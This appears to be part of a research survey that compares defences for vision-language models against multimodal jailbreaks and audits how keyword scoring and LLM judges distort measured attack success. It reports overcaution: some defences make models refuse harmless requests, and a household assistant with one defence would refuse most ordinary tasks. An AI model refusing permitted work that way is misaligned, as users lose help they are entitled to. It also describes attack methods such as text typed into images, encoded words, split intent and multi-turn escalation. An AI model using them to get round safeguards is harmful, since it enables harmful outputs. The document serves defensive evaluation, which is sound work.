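The keyword search and the judge also classified the same 246 responses to harmful requests. The search counted 72 responses as refusals, and the judge agreed on 30 of them. Precision, the share of flagged responses that were real refusals, was 30/72, or 42%. The judge found 43 refusals in total, so recall, the share of real refusals that the search caught, was 30/43, or 70%. The 246 responses were not a random sample, so neither percentage is an estimate for harmful requests in general.

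The 42 responses wrongly flagged as refusals would make a model look safer than it is, because refusing a harmful request counts as a success. Some of those responses may still have been harmless, since a model can fail to help without refusing. The search also missed 13 refusals, which would make a model look less safe than it is.

Other researchers have noticed the false flags but treat keyword rates as upper limits. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measures over-refusal with VLGuard's phrase list and warns that the list includes "self-care", "positivity" and "harm reduction", which could all occur in a helpful answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of text-only models, uses longer patterns such as "I'm unable to". The results matched the majority label of three human annotators on 80% of 200 responses, and the patterns flagged more refusals than the annotators did.

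True refusal rates are probably lower than reported in both cases, but a keyword rate isn't a strict upper limit because it can miss refusals. Nutfullin and colleagues estimated 138 refusals of harmless requests. Of these, 31 came directly from the system rather than from the judge's labels, and 27 of those 31 contained none of the listed words.

### Why the error does not cancel

A scorer that makes mistakes can still give a fair comparison if it makes them equally often with and without the defence. If it wrongly adds five points to both refusal rates, the difference stays the same. A rationale prompt breaks this condition because it puts words that mislead the scorer only into the defended responses.

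Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests, with or without a rationale prompt. Without the prompt, the scorer correctly counts 40 refusals. With it, 30 of the 60 answers begin by discussing harm, so the scorer mistakes them for refusals and counts 70. The prompt seems to have stopped 30 harmful answers but has stopped none. If the model also begins its answers to harmless requests by discussing harm, the scorer will count those as refusals too, and the prompt will look more restrictive than it is.

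The error can also come from the undefended responses. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested FigStep's defensive prompt on MiniGPT-v2 with MM-SafetyBench requests. The prompt cut the attack success rate from 65.75% to 5.08% by keyword scoring, but only from 23.92% to 17.82% by their GPT judge's scoring. Most of the undefended responses that keyword scoring counted as successful attacks were apparently not harmful, so the prompt could greatly reduce the keyword-scored rate just by making the model apologise.

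The hidden-state correction tested by Yin and colleagues adds no text to the request, but its gain also shrank sharply under an LLM judge, probably because the keyword search had missed many soft refusals, which decline without using a listed phrase, in the undefended responses. Judged refusals still rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and layer, while a random correction of the same size changed the average by only −0.4 points. Keyword scoring can therefore correctly show that a defence helps but greatly misstate how much.

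### High FigStep scores without a defence

With no defence, the eight models got keyword safety scores between 0.882 and 1.000 on FigStep. In VLGuard's earlier tests, the undefended LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 answered about nine in ten of these requests. Newer models may have nearly solved the problem, but these keyword scores are not enough to establish that.

Keyword scoring misread defensive prompts partly because it counted empty responses as safe. Three of the four Qwen models returned nothing to the harmless requests in one prompt format, and the FigStep runs used the same format. Nutfullin and colleagues reran the harmless requests in a format that worked, but the FigStep summaries don't include the number of empty responses. The full responses are also unavailable, so nobody can rescore them.

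Two of the InternVL models scored 1.000, and although empty responses are not a known problem for this family, its scores still depend on the word list. InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.882 with no defence, 0.996 with the static prompt and 1.000 with the rationale prompt. Without the responses, we can't tell whether the rationale prompt stopped the 59 attacks counted as successful with no defence or just added the word "harmful" to those 59 answers.

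The scores can also fall. On HarmBench, a set of harmful text requests, combining the static and rationale prompts lowered InternVL2.5-8B's score from 0.975 to 0.850. The drop could be a real loss of safety or another effect of the changed wording.

### What a valid claim requires

Nutfullin and colleagues now judge a claim about a defence by three conditions:

1. The model received the intended request.
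2. The defence ran as described.
3. The score measures what it is supposed to measure, which requires saved responses and labels checked against their meaning.

Their results on MM-SafetyBench and on a set of jailbreaks that use images failed the first condition, and their tests with optimised images failed the second. They have therefore withdrawn all of these results, including two of the more striking ones from the first version. In that version, the rationale prompt raised InternVL2.5-4B's safety score on MM-SafetyBench from 0.802 to 1.000, while the AdaShield-style prompt lowered it to 0.721.

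The four remaining safety tests fail the third condition because their responses are missing. The responses to harmless requests exist, but only one model judged them, so even the 0.52% figure doesn't fully meet the standard.

To make such checks possible, they recommend recording the exact inputs, prompts and model versions, and keeping the text shown to the user separate from votes, errors and empty outputs. They also recommend recording the scorer's settings and testing its labels against an independent judgement of meaning. Most of this takes little work if done from the start, but is hard to reconstruct later.

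### Limits of the audit

The defences were simplified versions of the published ones. The first version of the paper reported using AdaShield-Adaptive with a prompt pool, but the revised version describes a static prompt. The published RapGuard writes its rationale in a separate call and returns an ordinary answer unchanged if it passes the self-check, so most of its answers to harmless requests would lack the preamble that caused the scoring errors. The audit is therefore good evidence of how keyword scoring treats visible safety reasoning, but much weaker evidence of how well AdaShield or RapGuard works.

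The judge was a model from Anthropic's Haiku family, though Nutfullin and colleagues don't know the exact version. It saw shortened answers without the questions. They had 580 pairs of duplicate labels, which agreed 95.3% of the time on whether a response was a refusal. In nearly all the pairs that agreed, both labels were "answer". Agreement on refusals, by a measure that ignores those pairs, was only 18.2%. By the usual formula, these percentages mean that both labels were "refusal" in 3 pairs and the labels disagreed in 27.

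The estimates for individual models and defences are therefore unreliable. Resolving the conflicting labels differently can lower the highest estimate, 3.24% for InternVL2.5-8B with the static prompt, to as little as 0.4%. Statistical uncertainty alone allows a rate of up to 10.92% for some combinations of model and defence, and two combinations have no estimate.

The main finding, that most of the 7,532 flags were wrong, is much more secure. For most of them to be correct, the judge would have to have mistaken thousands of refusals for answers, and the duplicate labels show no sign of errors on that scale. The fixed wording in the flagged responses also explains why the keyword search mislabeled them.

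### Which earlier results had further checks

| Work | Main scoring | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard (Zong and colleagues) | Refusal phrases | Llama-Guard on some tests, and a human comparison |
| AdaShield (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | Refusal phrases | GPT judge, for the main results |
| Hidden-state corrections (Yin and colleagues) | Refusal phrases | LLM judge |
| RapGuard (Jiang, Tan and Yue) | GPT-4 | Manual verification |

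VLGuard's main safety results hold up well. On AdvBench requests with the added line, the phrase search counted 13.08% of responses from the post-hoc-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B as answers, and Llama-Guard rated 13.15% harmful. The phrase search works here because the trained models give a stock apology, which it can detect, and then actually decline.

The phrase search and Llama-Guard differ by about ten points in two of the results for trained models. Both results come from mixed LoRA training, but the differences run in opposite directions. For the 7B model, the search counted 0.19% of plain AdvBench requests as answered, while Llama-Guard rated 10.00% of the responses harmful. For the 13B model on requests with the added line, the search counted 11.15% as answered, while Llama-Guard rated only 0.96% harmful. Llama-Guard also makes mistakes. It passed a fake product review that LLaVA-1.5-13B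 had written on request, which the phrase search correctly counted as a successful attack. Zong and colleagues cite such errors as their reason for relying mainly on the search.

AdaShield's main gains for LLaVA also remain when a GPT judge replaces keyword scoring. On MM-SafetyBench, the static prompt lowered the attack success rate by 51 points under keyword scoring and 47 under the GPT judge. The gain on FigStep was also large by both measures. However, the judge's instructions limit "unsafe" to responses that "directly and fully violate" the topic's rule, so a partly harmful answer could be scored as safe. The judge also saw only the response, not the user's request.

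The results of the smaller experiments are less certain. The attack results for AdaShield's prompt-writing rules, retrieval method and transfer between models are based only on keyword scores. The XSTest results for VLGuard's helpfulness data and the results for refused medical questions also come from phrase searches. A large difference in these experiments may well be real, but a difference of a few points could come from a change in wording.

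An LLM judge avoids many of these errors, but someone must define a refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* has a judge prompt that counts answers with warnings as answers and redirections to safe alternatives as refusals. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of over-refusal in VLMs, includes a judge prompt with a separate category for indirect refusals, in which the model offers an alternative without answering the question. Separating redirections from answers matters for a defence like ReFrame, which replaces some requests with safer ones. A friendly answer to the replacement contains no apology, so a phrase search would probably count it as an answer even if the user's original question was harmless and went unanswered.

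## Fine-tuning and prompting tested on the same models

Papers on VLGuard and AdaShield used different judges, so readers can't tell from the published scores which works better. It is fairer to test both on the same models, with the same attacks and judge. *MMJ-Bench* did this in 2024 with models that are now old.

It turns 200 harmful text requests from HarmBench into two main types of attack. One type puts the harmful content in the picture, as FigStep does, and the other adds optimised noise to an image. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to label harmful responses, scores each attack as a success or failure.

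The researchers trained each model on VLGuard for one pass, with 5,000 ordinary examples mixed in. This took less than two hours on two graphics processors. In the table, "answered" is the average success rate, as a percentage, of the three text-in-image attacks they tried.

| Model | Answered, no defence | Answered, VLGuard | Answered, AdaShield-Adaptive | MM-Vet, no defence | MM-Vet, VLGuard | MM-Vet, AdaShield-Adaptive |
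|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 30.6 | 30.7 | 15.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 26.7 | 22.2 | 0.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 13.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 22.7 | 20.2 | 20.3 |

Both defences stopped nearly every attack on the two LLaVA models, but VLGuard barely helped Qwen-VL. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the training run changed Qwen-VL too little, since the model's MM-Vet score hardly moved either. VLGuard had a large effect when Ding and colleagues used it to train the newer Qwen2-VL, so the failure probably has more to do with this run than with Qwen models in general.

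AdaShield-Adaptive halved LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score, although the paper describes its effect on ordinary performance as minimal to positive. In AdaShield's own tests, the 13B version of the same model lost only half a point. AdaShield's similarity threshold should leave most ordinary questions without a safety prompt, so scores shouldn't change much. But in the paper's tests, one model lost 15 points and another gained 7. Either the system was adding prompts to ordinary questions, or the scores vary a lot between runs.

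AdaShield-Adaptive may also have had an advantage on the attacks. Its success rates all fit a test set of 175 requests rather than 200, so the other 25 probably went into its prompt pool. If so, the pool was built with examples of each attack, while VLGuard's training data contained none.

*MMJ-Bench* tested only VLGuard against images with optimised noise, because AdaShield targets text-in-image attacks. VLGuard cut the attack success rate to zero on both LLaVA models, a much better result than Zong and colleagues found. But the attacker in their test had full access to the model's weights, whereas most of the *MMJ-Bench* attacks used images optimised on a different model.

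### Stricter scoring in OmniSafeBench-MM

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collects 13 attacks and 15 defences in one toolkit. Its judge rates how harmful a response is on a scale of 1 to 10, then rates how well it fits the request and how detailed it is, each on a scale of 1 to 5. An attack succeeds only if all three ratings are at least 3, so a harmful but vague answer counts as a failed attack.

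AdaShield's static prompt and ECSO were tested on GPT-4o, but VLGuard was tested on LLaVA-1.5, so the results don't directly compare fine-tuning with prompting. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Type of attack | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o, static AdaShield | GPT-4o, ECSO | LLaVA-1.5, no defence | LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed words in the image (FigStep) | 9.67 | 1.27 | 8.27 | 15.47 | 0.00 |
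| Intent split between image and text (HIMRD) | 12.87 | 1.40 | 5.67 | 20.20 | 1.20 |
| Distracting images (CS-DJ) | 23.00 | 9.07 | 13.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Encoded words (MML) | 56.60 | 37.93 | 27.47 | 0.67 | 1.13 |

The static prompt worked well on GPT-4o when the harmful words were readable in the image, but most of the encoded requests that succeeded without the prompt also succeeded with it. This fits the prompt's focus on suspicious text and items.

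LLaVA-1.5 looks safer than GPT-4o against encoded words, probably because it can't decode them. Jia and colleagues suggest that the small rise after VLGuard training shows that fine-tuning created a new weakness. Their text gives the rise as 0.93% to 1.73%, which differs from their table. With rates this low, a few responses could account for the rise.

The closest thing to a direct comparison also uses LLaVA-1.5. The CoCa method has the model calculate its next word with and without a written safety prompt, then uses the difference to adjust its output. CoCa reduced successful split-intent attacks to 0.33%, compared with 1.20% for VLGuard. Both rates are very low. The main results cover only harmful requests, so they don't show which defence harmed ordinary answers more.

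ECSO did better here on encoded words than in the ReFrame experiments. The models differ, but the scoring may also contribute to the gap. Jia and colleagues don't count a harmful answer as a successful attack if it is too vague, and answering from a description instead of the image could make answers vaguer without making them safe.

### GuardAlign and ETA

Zhu and colleagues compared VLGuard-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with three defences that need no training: ECSO, ETA and their own method, GuardAlign.

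ETA ("evaluating then aligning") uses CLIP to check whether an image is unsafe, then adds a safety prefix such as "As an AI assistant". Zhu and colleagues find that detection can be inaccurate in complex scenes and that the prefix can lose influence as the model processes the request. The model may then refuse, write "However", and give the harmful answer anyway.

GuardAlign addresses these weaknesses in four steps:

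1. **Compare parts of the image.** Divide the image into patches. Use CLIP to compare each patch with several descriptions of each unsafe category.
2. **Measure the distance.** Calculate how closely the patches match the descriptions, using a method called optimal transport.
3. **Hide the closest matches.** Black out any patch whose distance score is at or below a threshold of 0.42.
4. **Strengthen the prefix.** Add the safety prefix, and increase the attention that the model's middle layers give to it.

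Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match one set of weighted items to another:

distance = minimum over T of Σ T(m, n) × (1 − cos(patch m, description n))

T(m, n) is the amount of weight moved from patch m to description n. The total moved from each patch must equal that patch's weight, and the total moved to each description must equal that description's weight. The cost is low when CLIP scores a patch and a description as similar. Patches that CLIP matches to a category more confidently are supposed to get more weight, but the printed formula gives them less.

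The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MD-Judge, a language model trained to assess safety, labelled the responses to SPA-VL's 265 harmful requests. TextVQA tests whether a model can read and reason about text in ordinary images.

| Defence | Unsafe responses, SPA-VL | TextVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.04 | 58.20 |
| ECSO | 23.40 | 58.15 |
| ETA | 16.98 | 58.15 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 12.96 | 57.80 |
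| GuardAlign | 10.31 | 58.95 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc, with GuardAlign | 9.37 | 58.00 |

GuardAlign's lead over VLGuard is about seven responses, too few to establish that GuardAlign is safer. Neither method's figure matches a whole number of responses out of 265, although the figures for no defence, ECSO and ETA all do. Averaging over several runs might explain this. The VLGuard result is at least plausible, since Chen and colleagues found a similar rate of 13.58% on the same requests.

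Most of GuardAlign's gain seems to come from blacking out parts of the image, because strengthening the prefix alone lowered unsafe responses only to 32.12%. GuardAlign is also fast, taking 42 minutes on the SPA-VL test, compared with 37 minutes for no defence and two and a half hours for ETA.

Zhu and colleagues say that fine-tuning often lowers ordinary performance. Average accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks did fall from 67.7% to 65.9% with post-hoc LoRA training, but it rose to 68.4% with mixed LoRA training, almost the same as GuardAlign's 68.5%. However, mixed training lowered the score on the reasoning part of another benchmark, MME, from 358 to 267 points.

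GPT-4 also compared answers to SPA-VL's harmless questions. It rated GuardAlign's answer at least as good as the undefended model's in 93.6% of cases, but at least as good as the post-hoc LoRA model's in only 53.2%. It preferred the LoRA model's answer in the other 46.8%, so it considered the two about equally helpful.

This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that a post-hoc VLGuard model refused most of the harmless SPA-VL questions. Either the judge rated many refusals as helpful, GuardAlign also refused often, or the two fine-tuned models behaved very differently. A refusal count for GuardAlign would help show which explanation is right.

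### One attack, scored from 15% to 90%

Even for LLaVA-1.5 with no defence, these studies report widely different success rates for FigStep-style attacks, as the next table shows.

| Study | Harmful requests from | Judge | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | FigStep | Refusal phrases | 90.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | FigStep | Refusal phrases | 86.4 |
| *MMJ-Bench* | HarmBench | GPT-4 | 84.0 |
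| Zhu and colleagues | FigStep | MD-Judge | 58.6 |
| *MMJ-Bench* | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 50.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | OmniSafeBench-MM | Harm, fit and detail | 15.5 |

Changing only the judge changes the rate by 28 points in Zhu and colleagues' tests and by 34 in *MMJ-Bench*. *MMJ-Bench* suggests that models often describe the harmful content in an image without doing what the user asked. GPT-4 counts such a description as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier may not. Jia and colleagues' rate is lower partly because they required detail, and perhaps also because they used different requests.

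The choice of judge affects how large a defence's benefit appears. VLGuard reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero in all three studies that tested it on this model, but that was a drop of 90 points by Zong and colleagues' measure and only 15 by Jia and colleagues'.

Searching for refusal phrases can also favour defences that produce stock refusals. GuardAlign let through 3.4% of FigStep requests according to MD-Judge but 25.4% according to a phrase search, because many of its responses were apparently safe but contained none of the listed phrases. VLGuard gives stock apologies that the search recognises, and it let through no FigStep requests according to either the search or Llama-Guard. VLGuard therefore seems slightly better than GuardAlign on this attack, but by much less than the phrase search suggests.

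### When the picture makes a request safe or unsafe

A model may have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this by comparing AdaShield-Adaptive with their own method, SafeCoDe. They used MSSBench, which pairs safe and dangerous situations, and MOSSBench, which contains harmless requests that look risky.

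SafeCoDe changes the probabilities of the model's next words in two ways. It first compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a noisy copy:

adjusted scores = scores with the real image − α × scores with the noisy image

With α at 0.3, this gives more weight to words that depend on what the picture shows. A second model, GPT-4o by default, classifies the request as safe or unsafe. SafeCoDe then makes refusal words more likely if the verdict is "unsafe" and less likely if it is "safe", but only for the first five tokens of the answer.

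The table uses MSSBench's conversational questions.

| Model | Defence | Safe situations, correct | Unsafe situations, correct | Harmless requests refused, MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | None | 99.50 | 2.50 | 7.33 |
| | AdaShield-Adaptive | 85.81 | 16.19 | 27.00 |
| | SafeCoDe | 97.32 | 30.10 | 6.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 94.17 | 7.33 | 5.02 |
| | AdaShield-Adaptive | 88.33 | 12.67 | 27.67 |
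| | SafeCoDe | 96.48 | 13.57 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 95.25 | 12.77 | 23.67 |
| | AdaShield-Adaptive | 81.74 | 31.83 | 37.00 |
| | SafeCoDe | 93.98 | 36.96 | 6.33 |

AdaShield-Adaptive made all three models more cautious, but it didn't make LLaVA-1.6 or Qwen2.5-VL better at distinguishing unsafe situations from safe ones. LLaVA-1.6 gained 13.69 points on unsafe situations and lost as many on safe ones. Qwen3-VL gained slightly more than it lost. These results are unsurprising because AdaShield's prompts target harmful content visible in an image, whereas the danger in MSSBench comes from the setting.

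MSSBench also tests whether models can decide when to carry out household actions, and AdaShield-Adaptive was far more restrictive on these tasks. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 14.51% to 74.44% in unsafe situations but lowered it from 93.14% to 38.89% in safe ones, so a household assistant with this defence would turn down most ordinary tasks.

SafeCoDe did better on both benchmarks, although its gain on unsafe conversational questions was small for Qwen2.5-VL. It also uses another model's verdict on every request. Qwen3-VL's overall MSSBench accuracy was 53.39% with no defence, 64.96% with verdicts from GPT-4o, 62.99% with its own verdicts, and 55.85% with verdicts from a 3B model. SafeCoDe also needs access to the model's output probabilities, so it can't be used with many closed models.

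Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA on safety examples derived from MM-SafetyBench. This improved its MSSBench accuracy but made it refuse more harmless MOSSBench requests, the same trade-off as with AdaShield-Adaptive. They did not train on VLGuard, so the result is better evidence about simple safety fine-tuning than about that dataset.

VLGuard training had mixed results. Ding and colleagues found that their VLGuard-trained Qwen2-VL-7B was much more restrictive on MSSBench than Qwen2.5-VL with AdaShield-Adaptive, but detected danger far more often. In the SafeGRPO experiments, VLGuard training made a model refuse nearly every MOSSBench request. The models and judges differed, so the results can't show which defence is better.

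At equal helpfulness, neither fine-tuning nor prompting has a clear lead. VLGuard and AdaShield-Adaptive both stopped almost all text-in-image attacks on LLaVA-1.6 without lowering its MM-Vet score, and VLGuard and GuardAlign had similar results on LLaVA-1.5. These comparisons mostly measure helpfulness with ordinary questions. Separating the methods would require running VLGuard and AdaShield on the same recent model, adjusting both until they refuse the same share of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, and comparing how many harmful requests each one lets through.

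### How irrelevant images affect the comparison

The effect of a blank image on refusals varies widely between models. *MMJ-Bench* gave six models the same 200 harmful requests, both as plain text and with a blank image. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded on five of the models, according to the HarmBench classifier.

| Model | Text only | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.0 | 59.0 |
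| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 25.0 | 73.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 7.0 | 4.5 |

A blank image made LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 much more likely to comply, had little effect on LLaVA-1.6, and made InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL slightly less likely to comply. The explanation that image training weakens refusals by shifting the model's internal state therefore seems to fit some models much better than others.

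Blank images can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues replaced MOSSBench's pictures with blank ones, LLaVA-1.6's refusal rate rose from 7.33% to 11.67%, while Qwen3-VL's stayed at about 24%.

This complicates before-and-after tests of defences that change the image. ECSO removes it, GuardAlign blacks out parts of it, and ReFrame sometimes withholds it. If refusals rise afterwards, the model may have responded to the defence's safety instruction or to the altered image. A useful control would make the same kind of change without the safety instruction. For GuardAlign, researchers could black out the same number of randomly chosen patches.

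Fine-tuning does not change the input image, but the comparison still requires the same image format before and after training. Nutfullin and colleagues found that one prompt format made several Qwen models return empty responses, so changing the format alone could look like a large change in safety.

Blank images also help check MSSBench's scoring. Without the picture, a model's two accuracy scores should add up to about 100. For Qwen3-VL, the total was 108.7, slightly more than the 108.0 with real pictures. The scoring must sometimes accept the same kind of answer in both situations, such as advice with a warning. Qwen3-VL's total of 113.6 with AdaShield-Adaptive is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks.

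### Whether newer models still need these repairs

Jia and colleagues also tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 with no added defence. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against six of them.

| Model | Typed words | Encoded words | Distracting images | Split intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.20 | 7.53 | 14.27 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 4.20 | 15.27 | 9.73 | 5.13 |
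| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.80 | 50.67 | 32.00 | 30.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.93 | 34.62 | 38.07 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.33 | 54.73 | 21.60 | 44.33 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 51.27 | 22.67 | 30.93 | 43.07 |

Simple text-in-image attacks still often worked on the open models, even under a strict scoring rule. So the near-perfect FigStep scores that Nutfullin and colleagues recorded for undefended Qwen-VL and InternVL models were probably too optimistic, although the models and requests differed. Teams that run these open models have good reason to add a defence.

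The case for a defensive prompt is weaker for the best closed models. Attacks using encoded words succeeded 15.27% of the time against GPT-5 with no added defence, compared with 37.93% against GPT-4o with AdaShield's static prompt. Attacks using distracting images succeeded about equally often (9.73% and 9.07%). GPT-4o with the prompt resisted the other two attacks better than GPT-5 did, so a prompt might also help GPT-5. But Jia and colleagues didn't test that combination, and the possible gain is only a few points.

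GuardAlign barely improved the safety of another closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhu and colleagues could use only its image-masking step, because strengthening the prefix requires access to the model's internals. The average safety score rose from 7.36 to 7.41 on SPA-VL and from 7.15 to 7.28 on MM-SafetyBench, differences small enough that they could easily be noise.

Conversations remain difficult even for stronger models. *MTMCS-Bench* tests 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on dialogues with three user messages about an image. In some, harmless questions gradually lead to a dangerous request. In others, the user states a harmful aim at the start and then asks questions that seem innocent. Each harmful dialogue has a safe counterpart that differs only in the user's intent, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. GPT-5-mini rates each model's safety in the harmful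 dialogues and its helpfulness in the safe ones.

The models tended either to miss risks that emerged gradually or to refuse harmless dialogues. Five added defences, including AdaShield-Adaptive, prevented only some of these failures and created new conflicts between safety and helpfulness. AdaShield-Adaptive seems poorly suited to this test. If it compares only the latest message with its stored requests, a harmful aim stated in an earlier message won't affect which prompt it chooses.
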